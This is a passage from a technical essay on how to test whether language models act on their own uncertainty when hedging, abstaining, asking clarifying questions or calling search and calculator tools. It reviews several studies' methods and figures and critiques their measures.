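The habitual hedge scores highest, although it doesn't show a reader which answers are doubtful. The responsive hedge ranks all five answers correctly but scores lower because its stated confidence is too high throughout. Only the third model's wording could express a credence, and that credence may be inflated.

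If confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that words every answer with the same decisiveness d scores 1 − (d² + (1 − d)²)/2. At d = 0.5 the score is 0.75, higher than any model scored in Yona and colleagues' experiment. An experimenter testing whether hedges respond to confidence should therefore report how decisiveness changes with confidence, as well as the average gap between the two.

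Even if a model hedges some answers and not others, it may be responding to the topic rather than to its own uncertainty. A model trained to be careful about medicine might hedge every medical answer. If its medical answers were also less consistent, hedging would correlate with inconsistency even though the topic caused the hedging. The controls for abstention apply here too.

### Sixteen models and better prompts

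*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten sets of questions, including maths, science and common sense. Without any instruction to hedge, the models' average scores were between 0.36 and 0.54. With the best of four hedging prompts for each set of questions, they were between 0.50 and 0.62, though the choice of prompt made little difference. None of twelve strategies that were more elaborate, such as worked examples and step-by-step instructions, raised a model's average on three sets of factual questions above 0.66. A model could also get 0.66 by wording every answer with the same decisiveness, 0.8.

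The rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence was between −0.22 and 0.23 in 14 of the 16 models. Llama 3.1 8B had the strongest correlation, 0.65, before it was trained to follow instructions, and −0.09 afterward. However, these correlations compare averages over whole sets of questions, so they would not show whether a model hedged on the right questions within each set.

Measurement error may also hide some of the relationship. Liu and colleagues compared their decisiveness scores with people's ratings of the same hedges and found a correlation of 0.67. The 2024 study's scoring method had a correlation of only 0.21, so that study may have underestimated how well hedges followed confidence. The choice of confidence measure matters too. Liu and colleagues used agreement across samples after other measures matched the wording poorly in preliminary experiments.

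They also report that some methods for making confidence more accurate greatly reduce faithfulness. With two such methods, scores fell from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. This drop is hard to interpret. If confidence were spread evenly over the whole range, the lowest possible score would be 0.25, from wording that is fully decisive at low confidence and fully doubtful at high confidence. All but two of the 32 scores are below that, so the confidence values must have been bunched together, and this probably caused at least part of the drop, rather than worse hedging.

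In Liu and colleagues' own method, one model writes instructions that encourage another to reflect on its confidence before answering. They report that this improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and that people preferred the resulting answers to the originals 83% of the time. Some of the improvement could come from habitual hedging, since a model that went from never hedging to always saying "maybe" would improve its score by 50%.

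Liu and colleagues ran these experiments before the release of Gemini 2.5, so the low scores may not hold for 2026 models. But the distinction between habitual and responsive hedging applies to any model.

Both studies excluded questions that the model declined to answer, and neither tested whether hedges correlate with later actions. An experimenter could test this by taking hedged and plain answers, removing the hedges, and asking the model whether to stand by each answer. If the hedges were left in, the model might base its decision only on that wording.

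### Stated confidence and the later choice

Kumaran ran an experiment of this kind with stated confidence, in which models rated their answers before learning that they could withdraw them. For each confidence signal, he calculated the decision-truth gap:

gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness.

A positive gap means the signal predicts whether the model will withdraw the answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. The table shows results for confidence stated as a number and for log-probability confidence on SimpleQA. Because of rounding, some gaps differ by 0.01 from the difference between the figures beside them.

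| Model | Stated number: abstention | Stated number: correctness | Gap | Log-probability: abstention | Log-probability: correctness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.60 | +0.24 | 0.84 | 0.74 | +0.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.88 | 0.62 | +0.25 | 0.67 | 0.73 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.78 | 0.55 | +0.23 | 0.77 | 0.62 | +0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.60 | 0.51 | +0.10 | 0.62 | 0.66 | −0.04 |

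The gap for verbal confidence averaged +0.16 over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. The average gap for log-probability confidence, over 23 combinations, was indistinguishable from zero, although the table shows clear gaps for GPT-4o and Gemma 3. The 46 results aren't independent, because they come from eight models. Kumaran counted Qwen 3 235B as two of the eight because he ran it with and without reasoning.

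The result holds without the cautious wording that made Phase 2 of Kumaran and colleagues' experiment hard to interpret. Removing that wording lowered GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35% but left the gaps for verbal confidence about as large. Verbal confidence also had a positive gap in 15 of 16 combinations for reasoning models. But in those tests, the prompts for both the confidence rating and the later choice included the model's earlier reasoning, so a doubt written there could have both lowered the rating and led the model to abstain.

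The gap is mostly due to how poorly verbal confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, rather than to how well it predicts abstention. For models that didn't reason first, verbal confidence on the labelled scale had a median AUROC of 0.74 for abstention, only slightly higher than the 0.72 for log-probability confidence. For correctness, the medians were 0.60 for verbal confidence and 0.72 for log-probability confidence.

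The lack of a gap also doesn't show that a model makes better use of its log-probability confidence. Model A had a large gap, and its confidence completely determined its choices. If log-probability confidence predicts abstention no better than it predicts correctness, other factors must also be affecting the choice.

### Two explanations of the gap

Kumaran compares two possible explanations for the gap. In the first, verbal confidence is a noisy reading of the evidence that the answer is right, and the model abstains when the reading falls below a threshold. In the second, verbal confidence is the sum of that evidence and a separate inclination to commit or abstain, unrelated to correctness. Both explanations predict a gap, so he uses a residual analysis to distinguish them.

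He used log-probability confidence as a stand-in for the evidence, since it was the best available predictor of correctness. For each model and question set, he fitted a straight line that predicted verbal confidence from log-probability confidence:

verbal confidence = α + β × log-probability confidence + residual.

The residual is the model's stated confidence minus what the line predicts. Kumaran expected it to predict neither correctness nor abstention if the first account was right, and only abstention if the second was. On the labelled scale, it predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64 and correctness with a median of 0.49, which is about chance. When he reversed the analysis, the part of log-probability confidence that stated confidence couldn't account for predicted both, with medians of 0.63 for abstention and 0.69 for correctness. He concludes that stated confidence partly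 reflects an inclination to commit to an answer that isn't evidence about whether the answer is correct.

The strength of this result varies between models. For Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, the residual kept about 90% of the labelled scale's ability to predict abstention above chance. For GPT-4o, it kept only 17%, though the residual from GPT-4o's numerical ratings kept 52%.

The analysis also doesn't distinguish between the two accounts as Kumaran states them. If the model abstains when a noisy reading is low, the noise affects the choice, so the residual should predict abstention under the first account too. Suppose two answers each have a log-probability confidence of 60% and are equally likely to be right. The model overestimates its chances on the first and states 80%, but underestimates them on the second and states 40%. If it abstains below two-thirds, it keeps the first answer and withdraws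 the second. The residuals of +20 and −20 points predict these choices perfectly but don't help predict which answer is right, even though the model was only trying to judge correctness.

The residual would predict neither outcome only if the noise affected the stated rating but not the choice. The results count against noise of that kind, because the model rated its confidence and made its choice in separate prompts, and the residual still predicted the choice. The results don't settle whether the rating and the choice share an inclination to commit or a mistaken estimate of how likely the model is to be right.

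Kumaran's strongest evidence that the residual isn't merely an estimate of correctness is that, in several cases, a lower residual went with both more abstention and more correct answers. For Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, the residual's AUROC for correctness was 0.41, below the chance level of 0.5. But the subtraction could produce such a result by itself. If verbal and log-probability confidence overlap partly for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as a preference for familiar options, subtracting one from the other removes more evidence about correctness than verbal confidence contained, which leaves the residual slightly higher for wrong answers.

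### Use without accuracy, and accuracy without use

Kumaran and colleagues had already found that verbal confidence helps predict abstention even in a regression that controls for log-probability confidence and question difficulty. This was true of all four models in their main analysis, both when the models could abstain freely and when the prompt set a threshold. Log-probability confidence also helped predict abstention when the regression included verbal confidence. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and verbal confidence predicted correctness less well than log-probability confidence in all four models.

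A model's stated confidence can therefore help guide its choices, or at least reflect something that does, while being a poor estimate of whether its answer is right. For Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, confidence on the labelled scale predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.80 but correctness with only 0.52. Someone using these ratings could predict fairly well which answers the model would withdraw, but would do little better than chance at deciding which answers to trust.

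Most of Qwen 3 235B's best information about whether its answer was right seems to have had little effect on whether it abstained. For the model without reasoning, Kumaran calculated what each of three confidence measures contributed beyond the other two. On SimpleQA, the unique contribution of log-probability confidence was 79% of what the three measures together explained about correctness, but only 0.5% of what they explained about abstention. For the model's stated confidence, the figures were 0.2% and 64%. Log-probability confidence did predict abstention somewhat, but almost entirely through information it shared with the other measures.

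A number's accuracy is thus no reason to accept or deny that it is the model's credence. Recalibrating the numbers in a case like Gemma 4's would also help the user little, because it can't separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same rating.

### A credence or a readiness to commit

If verbal confidence correlates better with the model's choice to answer or abstain than with whether the answer is right, it may measure how ready the model is to commit to its answer rather than how likely it thinks the answer is to be right. Kumaran favours this interpretation, and it fits well with the finding that activations just after the answer predicted later abstention better than any stated confidence did. He doesn't rule out that verbal confidence is a form of confidence, since a subjective estimate of being right can be badly wrong and still be an estimate.

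On Ramsey's account, a credence is itself a readiness to act, so it differs less sharply from a readiness to commit than it might seem. But a readiness to commit already includes some view of how bad a mistake would be, while a credence of 0.6 should combine with any set of stakes. Two models could both have a credence of 0.6 that the Forth Bridge opened in 1890, and the more cautious one would be less ready to commit.

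One of Kumaran's results suggests that the ratings aren't just decisions made in advance. He collected GPT-4o's ratings once and used them to predict its choices under both the cautious and the neutral prompt. The model's decision changed between the two prompts on at least 37% of the SimpleQA questions, yet the same ratings predicted abstention under both. This would happen if the model compared a graded quantity with a movable threshold. That quantity could be a credence or a graded inclination to commit to an answer.

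A credence can also be unrelated to correctness if the model forms it from poor cues. Kumaran compares verbal confidence to theories of human confidence in which people judge an answer after choosing it, partly by how easily it came to mind. A model might similarly rate an answer highly because it contains a familiar name. If familiarity is a bad guide on hard questions, the rating will be of little use for predicting which answers are right. It will still be the model's estimate of how likely it is to be right, and the model may act on it.

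The test proposed earlier was to raise the stakes, which should lower stated confidence if it expresses a readiness to commit, but not if it expresses a credence. In RiskEval, stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, but the models' readiness to answer hardly changed either, so the result fits both interpretations. The test is informative only for a model whose choices respond to the stakes.

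For such a model, an experimenter can also check whether ratings collected beforehand predict the penalty at which it withdraws each answer. If it withdraws low-rated answers first, but not at the penalties that the threshold rule gives, the ratings may reflect its readiness to commit, or its credence on a distorted scale. Letting the model look up the answer first can help distinguish these, because a model with low credence in its answer has a reason to check it, while one that is only reluctant to commit does not.

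## Testing clarifying questions

A model that is unsure can also ask the user a question, but this only helps if it is unsure what the user wants. Suppose someone asks when "the bridge over the Forth" opened. A model may have the right dates for both the railway bridge (1890) and the road bridge (1964) but be unable to tell which bridge the user means, which the user can easily clarify. If it is clear which bridge the user means but the model is unsure of the date, it should search or decline to answer, because the user presumably doesn't know the date either.

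Ordinary confidence measures combine uncertainty about what the user means with uncertainty about the facts. If a model is 60% confident that the user means the railway bridge and 95% confident that this bridge opened in 1890, it is 57% confident that "1890" is the answer the user wants. It could be equally confident if the question were clear but it remembered the date poorly. To find out whether clarifying questions follow uncertainty about intent, an experimenter has to measure the model's probabilities for the possible meanings of the request.

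### When asking pays

Suppose a user tells an agent to order a poster of the bridge, and the agent is 60% confident that she means the railway bridge and 40% confident that she means the road bridge. The agent loses 10 points for ordering the wrong poster and 2 points for asking her which bridge she means. If it orders the likelier poster, it loses 0.4 × 10 = 4 points on average. If it asks and she answers clearly, it loses only 2 points, so it should ask.

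Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general rule. Let V(b) be the expected value of the best action given the agent's current belief b, and V(b_y) its value after the user gives answer y. The net value of a question with cost c is

Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b) − c,

and the agent should ask only if this is positive. With two readings and a reliable answer, the agent should ask when (1 − p)L > c, where p is the probability of the likelier reading and L is the loss for acting on the wrong one.

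| Probability of the likelier reading | Loss if wrong | Expected loss from acting | Best choice if asking costs 2 | Best choice if asking costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 4 | Ask | Act |
| 60% | 30 | 12 | Ask | Ask |
| 90% | 10 | 1 | Act | Act |
| 90% | 30 | 3 | Ask | Act |

No fixed confidence threshold gives the right choice in every row, because the threshold depends on the loss and the cost of asking.

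Uncertainty about intent isn't always a reason to ask. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that a question has no positive information value if the answer can't change the agent's beliefs, what it is authorised to do or the value of its later actions. For example, if the shop sells only posters of the railway bridge, the agent may have little reason to ask which bridge the user prefers. The agent may also have an easier alternative to asking. It could give both opening dates, or act first and let the user correct it, an option that *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes in its calculation. A test should therefore exclude such alternatives or assign them a stated penalty.

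### Procedure

The experimenter starts with requests that have a few known readings, and checks that the model can respond correctly under each. In a separate conversation that doesn't mention clarifying questions, the experimenter asks the model for the probability of each reading, or has it act on the request several times and counts how often it follows each reading.

The experimenter then lets the model choose between acting and asking, and states the loss for a mistake (L) and the penalty for asking (c). The experimenter can vary the ambiguity by changing the context, for instance by adding that the user collects pictures of trains, or vary the stakes by keeping the request the same and changing L or c. A model that acts on its uncertainty should respond to both changes, and should switch from acting to asking near the point where (1 − p)L equals c.

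Researchers can also calculate whether a question was worth asking without measuring the model's beliefs. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses a solver to calculate how much worse an agent's plan would be without each missing fact. This measures how useful the question was, but not whether it came from uncertainty. If an agent didn't notice that a fact was missing, it had no uncertainty to act on, even if asking would have been useful.

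### How people respond to uncertainty and cost

*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) varied uncertainty and cost separately, but all its participants were people. In the first experiment, 125 people chose replies to questions such as "What drinks do you have?" In some cases the customer was equally likely to want a cocktail or a soft drink, and in others the customer almost certainly wanted a particular one of the two. The bar had two or four drinks of each kind. Participants could list all the drinks, list only one kind or ask what the customer wanted.

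With the longer menu, greater uncertainty multiplied the odds of asking by about five. With the shorter menu, it had no reliable effect on asking, and people listed everything more often instead.

Tsvilodub and colleagues explain this with expected regret, the average loss from taking the best action now rather than after learning the truth. In the poster example, it is 4 points. In their model, the probability of asking is

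1 / (1 + e^(−τ(R − c))),

where R is the expected regret, c is the regret at which a person is equally likely to ask or not, and τ sets how sharply asking increases around that point. With the average fitted values, the formula gives about a 62% chance of asking for the long menu with high uncertainty and 49% with low uncertainty. For the short menu, it gives 44% in both cases, because listing four drinks is easy whatever the customer wants.

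In the second experiment, 120 people rated how likely they would be to take each of several actions after an instruction such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" Adding a second cabinet raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100, but adding a third made no difference. That could be rational, since a 50% chance of opening the wrong cabinet may be enough reason to ask. When a mistake would be more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, the rating for asking rose by 4.5 points. Neither experiment varied how inconvenient it was to ask.

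### Models told to ask when uncertain

*Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) tested three vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In each round, the model saw three grids of coloured squares and had to pick the one that a person had described in an earlier experiment. The researchers first ran each round five times without mentioning questions, and measured the model's confidence by how much its answers agreed. They then told the model that it must ask a question if it was uncertain.

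| Model | Accuracy without questions | Confidence | Share of rounds on which it asked | Earlier accuracy on those rounds | Earlier confidence on those rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 53% | 88% | 0% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 77% | 91% | 24% | 78% | 87% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91% | 99% | 13% | 71% | 96% |

GPT-5-mini asked clarifying questions mainly on rounds where it was more likely to be wrong. It asked on 6% of the easiest rounds and 17% of the others. But its measured confidence was almost always close to 100%, so its questions are more clearly linked to difficulty than to confidence.

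On these 481 rounds, the larger Qwen model chose when to ask no better than chance. On the full set of nearly 12,000 rounds, it chose slightly better than chance, since its earlier accuracy was 63% on the rounds where it asked and 71% overall. Ali and colleagues report that 80% of its replies were either correct or a question, and suggest that it was asking where it would otherwise have been wrong. However, a model that asked on a random 24% of rounds and kept its 77% accuracy on the rest would score about 83% on the same measure.

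One of the researchers then answered the larger Qwen model's 116 questions. Only 42% were relevant to the task, and many were as general as "Could you please clarify which grid you are referring to?" After the model received the answers, its accuracy on those rounds fell from 78% to 74%. Some of its uncertainty may have come from difficulty seeing the colours, which a better description wouldn't necessarily fix.

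### Questions and beliefs in a puzzle task

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, measured beliefs about intent more directly. They took about 550 instructions that people had given an AI partner in a puzzle game and replayed them to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Each model had to place one of 24 pieces, and in a separate call it gave the probability that the person meant each piece. The researchers summarised these probabilities by their entropy,

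H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Entropy is 0 if the model is certain, 0.67 if it is split 60–40 between two pieces, and 3.18 if all 24 are equally likely. The table gives the average entropy for the version of the task with images.

| Model | Asked, with images | Asked, with text descriptions | Entropy when it placed no piece | Entropy when it placed a piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 1.6% | 1.87 | 1.58 |
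| GPT-5 | 16.7% | 23.8% | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.2% | 8.8% | 1.16 | 0.72 |

All three models were more likely to withhold a piece when their entropy was higher, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.39 across the two versions. Poelitz and colleagues treat withholding a piece as asking a question, but GPT-5 placed no piece on 23% of the turns with images and asked for clarification on only about 17%.

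The researchers also varied two sources of ambiguity. When they made the instructions vaguer in steps, down to "Place the next piece", entropy rose and the models placed fewer pieces. The share of turns on which GPT-5 placed a piece fell by about 24 percentage points per step. When they kept the instruction the same and added similar-looking pieces, accuracy fell by 12 to 25 points per step, but entropy rose only slightly and the models generally placed pieces as often as before. Often a model had become confident in one of the similar pieces instead.

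We would expect this pattern if the models acted on their beliefs, since they withheld more pieces only when entropy rose substantially. But we would also expect it if they habitually responded to vague wording. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by comparing turns with identical instructions but different entropies, using boards where the models notice the ambiguity.

In the new experiments, people only judged recorded placements. With the AI partner's original messages, they accepted 78% of its wrong placements, so they were unlikely to catch a mistake the model made without asking.

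### Questions for the wrong reasons

A model may ask a clarifying question because a request looks ambiguous, even when the context makes it clear. A test can check for this by varying how ambiguous a request looks independently of how ambiguous it is in context. For example, "the bridge over the Forth" could refer to several bridges, but it means the rail bridge if the user has just been discussing trains. "Email it to Sam" looks clear, but is ambiguous if the address book contains two Sams. A model that responds to its own uncertainty should ask only in the second case, provided that its measured probabilities show it has taken the context into account.

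A model may also ask out of habit. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) compared models with people who had built structures together in Minecraft. The prompt for the building role told models to include a question if an instruction was potentially unclear, and the required reply format had a space for one. Llama 3.3 70B asked 383 questions, but only five were relevant to the ambiguous object references that the researchers checked. The people had asked about none of those references, preferring to act and then check with questions such as "like that?"

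To test whether a model asks questions out of habit, the experimenter can include clear requests and give the model stronger reasons not to ask. A habitual asker will keep asking in both cases. The content of the question is also evidence. "Do you mean the railway bridge or the road bridge?" mentions the specific readings the model should be undecided between, whereas "Could you clarify?" would fit any request.

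### Failing to ask

The opposite error is to recognise an ambiguity and answer anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models, the newest being GPT-4.1, on 575 ambiguous and 425 clear questions. When they asked the models to judge whether each question was ambiguous, most recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they asked the models to answer the same questions, even those that sought clarification most often did so in only about 5% of replies to ambiguous questions.

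The gap may be smaller than it looks, because most of the models also labeled many clear questions ambiguous. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards immediate answers, but they didn't test this. They also prompted the models for an answer, which gave the models a reason not to ask for clarification.

If training has only made a model reluctant to ask, the model should still ask when the loss for a mistake is large enough, just as it would if it had a fixed preference for answering. With a 60–40 split between two interpretations and a stated penalty of 2 points for asking, a reluctance worth 5 points would raise the loss at which the model starts asking from 5 points to 17.5.

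Developers can train models to ask clarifying questions more often. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes a method that simulates users and favours questions that lead to more accurate final answers. However, a model trained this way could learn which kinds of request usually need a question without using its own uncertainty.

### When an outside score triggers the question

In Dong and colleagues' system, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash estimates the probability of each thing the user might want, and a program uses those estimates to calculate whether a question is worth asking. The system did at least as well as the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the program decides whether to ask, so the result doesn't show that the model would act on its estimates by itself.

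*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) uses uncertainty from other models. Five models answer the same request, and a program groups the answers by meaning and calculates their entropy. An entropy of at least 0.45 counts as a sign that the request needs clarification. With natural logarithms, a 4–1 split has an entropy of 0.50, so one different answer is enough. Another model judges whether the request lacks essential information. If the two signals conflict, a further model makes the decision.

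Disagreement between answers doesn't show that a request is ambiguous. Five models could give different dates for an obscure bridge even if it was clear which bridge the user meant. The separate judgement of the request may catch some of these cases.

Yang and colleagues use this procedure to create training data for a model with 8 billion parameters, which then decides by itself whether to ask a clarifying question. On three benchmarks, the trained model correctly identified whether a request needed clarification 82%, 87% and 65% of the time, compared with 72%, 85% and 60% for the full procedure.

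The outside score therefore doesn't trigger the trained model's questions, but the model may have learned which requests tend to divide the other five models. Yang and colleagues call the signal "model-intrinsic uncertainty", although it doesn't come from the model they train. An experimenter could measure the trained model's own probabilities for the readings and find requests where it is undecided but the others agree, or the reverse. The model is probably using its own uncertainty if it asks only when it is undecided, but has more likely learned to predict the others' disagreement if it asks when they disagree.

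## Testing searches, tool calls and requests for help

If the user clearly means the railway bridge but the model is unsure when it opened, the model can look up the date, much as Ramsey's traveller can cross the fields to ask the way. The less sure the model is of its answer, the more a search is worth, so how much it will give up to search is evidence of its credence.

Suppose a right answer is worth V points more than a wrong one, and a search costs c points. If the model has a chance p of being right without the search and q with it, searching pays when

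(q − p)V > c.

Suppose there are only two plausible dates, the source is right 90% of the time, and V is 10. A model with a credence of 0.6 in 1890 should adopt whatever date the source gives, so q is 0.9 and the model should be willing to give up as many as 3 points to consult it. A model with a credence of 0.95 should give up none, because it should keep its answer even if the source disagrees.

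### Why need depends on the model

Researchers have often had people or a strong model label which questions need a tool. This works for extreme cases, such as today's weather, but not for 504 × 61, which one model may reliably get right and another may not. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines need by each model's own performance. The researchers ask a model each question ten times without tools and count a tool as necessary if the model fails at least once.

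This is a strict standard. A model with a 90% chance of success on each attempt has only a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so the definition often counts a tool as necessary where the model would usually have been right. When Cheng and colleagues raised the number of attempts from 5 to 15, the average share of arithmetic problems counted as needing a tool rose from 26% to 35%. Recording the success rate itself, such as seven out of ten, is more informative because an accurate credence would match that rate.

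A tool may not help even when the model needs it. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, distinguish a model's need for a tool from the tool's utility, which is the model's score with the tool minus its score without it. They asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to describe 500 entities that people had mentioned in real chats. Searching improved 44% of the descriptions that were inaccurate without it but worsened 32% of the accurate ones.

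### Procedure

The experimenter first asks each question repeatedly without a tool to find out how often the model succeeds, and measures the model's confidence in separate conversations that don't mention tools. The experimenter then offers the tool on the same questions, preferably at a stated price, and compares the model's calls with its success rate without the tool and with its confidence. The table gives an invented result for 100 questions.

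| | Searched | Didn't search |
|---|---|---|
| Needed a search | 25 | 15 |
| Didn't need a search | 10 | 50 |

The model made the wrong decision on 25 questions, but the table doesn't show why. If it was 95% confident on the 15 questions where it should have searched and 30% confident on the 10 where it searched needlessly, then its searches followed its confidence, but its confidence was wrong. If it was instead 30% confident on the 15 and 95% confident on the 10, then its confidence was right, but its searches didn't follow it.

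The experimenter shouldn't ask the model whether it needs a tool just before offering one. Cheng and colleagues tried this with four models, and the question changed their decisions on 18% to 49% of the problems. The models' yes-or-no answers were also poor predictors of whether they needed a tool. Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" for all 817 factual questions, although it needed a tool for 28% of them.

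### Needed and unneeded calls in four models

Cheng and colleagues gave the same four models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for the factual questions, which came from the TruthfulQA benchmark. The table shows the arithmetic results. The last two columns, calculated from the counts, give the share of problems on which each model used the calculator.

| Model | Needed, called | Needed, not called | Not needed, called | Not needed, not called | Call rate when needed | Call rate when not needed |
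|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 438 | 140 | 1,526 | 1,896 | 76% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 253 | 581 | 481 | 2,685 | 30% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 419 | 1,204 | 335 | 2,042 | 26% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 526 | 1,559 | 600 | 1,315 | 25% | 31% |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise the mismatch rate, the share of questions on which a model's decision about calling a tool doesn't match its need for one. It was between 26.5% and 54.0% on arithmetic and between 30.8% and 41.8% on TruthfulQA. This rate is a poor measure of whether calls respond to need, because in seven of the eight combinations of model and task, a model that never called a tool would have had a lower rate. Qwen3-8B's calls depended on need the most, but its mismatch rate on arithmetic was higher than Qwen3-4B's, 41.7% against 26.5%, because it called the calculator so often.

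Using the calculator carried no penalty, so checking an easy sum with it is hardly a mistake. Failing to use it on a problem the model often gets wrong is better evidence that the model isn't acting on its uncertainty, if it has any. A general reluctance to use tools doesn't explain these failures, because Qwen3-8B used the calculator too often but searched too rarely.

### Probes for need and for action

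Cheng and colleagues tested whether the models had information about when they needed a tool that they weren't using to decide whether to call one. They trained two linear probes on each model's activations from before it replied, one to predict whether the model needed a tool and the other to predict whether it would call one. The probe for tool calls worked well almost everywhere in the network. The probe for need worked well on arithmetic for most models, but on TruthfulQA it worked well only at fewer positions.

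Each probe defines a direction in the model's activations. In the late layers at the last token, from which the model computes the start of its reply, the two directions were nearly at right angles. In the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, their cosine similarity at the final layer was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA. Cheng and colleagues think this explains why information about need doesn't reach the decision. But the angle may only reflect the mismatch between need and calls, since probes trained on two nearly unrelated labels will usually have nearly unrelated directions. In the four smaller models, the correlation between need and calls was at most 0.23 on either task.

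Cheng and colleagues then traced each question for Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B from actual need to the need probe's prediction to the model's decision. In most mismatches, the probe predicted need correctly but the model did the opposite, which they call a knowing-doing gap. Many of these mismatches occurred where the probe's prediction was almost certain, so the gap wasn't limited to borderline cases.

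Another experiment gives a minimum for the share of mismatches that arose this way. Cheng and colleagues forced the model to call a tool whenever the probe predicted that it needed one and blocked calls otherwise, so any remaining mismatches were the probe's errors. On new arithmetic problems, mismatches fell from 42% to 9% for Qwen3-8B and from 38% to 15% for Llama 3.1 8B. The probe was therefore right in at least 77% and 61% of the original mismatches, respectively. On TruthfulQA the minimums were only 35% and 45%, so the evidence for a gap is stronger on arithmetic.

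### Whether the model knows what the probe finds

The term "knowing-doing gap" implies that the model knows it needs a tool. But the researchers trained the probe on labels showing which questions the model had failed, and the probe may have predicted those failures by combining other information. In arithmetic, problems with longer numbers and more steps are harder. A model has to represent the length of a number to do the sum, so a probe could learn that long numbers usually mean failure even if the model doesn't. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the need for a tool is easier to detect in arithmetic because the difficulty is visible in the problem.

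Several controls would help distinguish these possibilities. The experimenter could train the probe only on problems of one kind, such as multiplying two three-digit numbers, or check whether the probe beats a simple predictor based on the length of the problem. Questions that one model can answer and another can't are also useful. If a probe trained on Llama's activations predicts Qwen's failures as accurately as Llama's, it is probably detecting how difficult questions are in general.

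Even a probe that passes these checks might find information that the model doesn't use in its decision, which would fail Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition. Cheng and colleagues steered the models along the action direction and corrected between 66% and 100% of the mismatched decisions they targeted. They didn't steer along the need direction because, they said, no output directly shows what a model believes about need. But they could measure tool calls. If steering towards need made the model call the tool more often, especially when calls had little downside, that would be evidence that the model uses the signal. Without such an experiment, we know only that the need signal correlates with failure, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge.

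*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) used a linear probe to predict whether the model needed a tool before it replied, then started the reply with a sentence that steered the decision. This reduced tool calls by 38% with a 1.7% loss of accuracy, while the best alternatives at similar accuracy reduced calls by only 4.2%. The model's activations therefore contained useful information, but the method relied on a probe that researchers had trained to turn that information into a decision.

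### Why searching every time fails the test

Wu and colleagues compared seven models' own decisions about searching with three other policies. The table shows how accurately four of the models described the 500 entities. The last column uses the better of each entity's two results, with and without searching.

| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides (share searched) | Best in hindsight (share searched) |
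|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |

Llama searched every time, and the search engine's results raised its score from 0.58 to 0.70. But it would have searched whether its confidence was 5% or 99%, so its decisions are no more evidence of a credence than those of the Forth Bridge model, which always answers. Mistral, which never searched, also fails the test because its decisions didn't depend on its confidence, although it scored no worse than Llama.

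If searches were never penalized and never misleading, a model that used its confidence perfectly would also search every time, and the test couldn't distinguish it from Llama. The experimenter therefore has to penalize searches or use a source that sometimes misleads. A model that still searches on every question, including those it always gets right, isn't using its confidence to decide when to search.

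GPT-5.5 did vary its decisions, but it scored no better than if it had never searched. It also sometimes searched for entities that it had said, in a separate prompt, it needed no help with. The hindsight score of 0.94 exaggerates how much better it could have done, because scores vary by chance between attempts. Taking the better of two attempts would raise the average even if neither used a search.

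### Price and budget

Wu and colleagues also told models that each search had a price, from $0 to $10,000, and that they had $10,000 to spend on 500 questions. Some prompts also stated how many searches the model could still afford. The models responded unevenly to the price, sometimes in ways that made their results worse, and they often exceeded the budget.

Wu and colleagues also found that models used their limited searches on the wrong questions. They compared the first searches a model made with the ones that were most useful in hindsight. This comparison is unfair because a model that sees one question at a time can't know whether a harder one will follow.

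Deducting a fixed number of points for each search would be a better test. With V = 10 and a source that is right 90% of the time, a model should stop searching when the deduction reaches 3 points if its credence is 0.6, or 1 point if its credence is 0.8. An experimenter could also test delay by deducting points for each minute a search takes.

### Stopping and updating

A model that searches because it is unsure should stop when it is sure enough. In the example with two plausible dates, if the source agrees with 1890, the model's credence should rise from 0.6 to

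(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.93.

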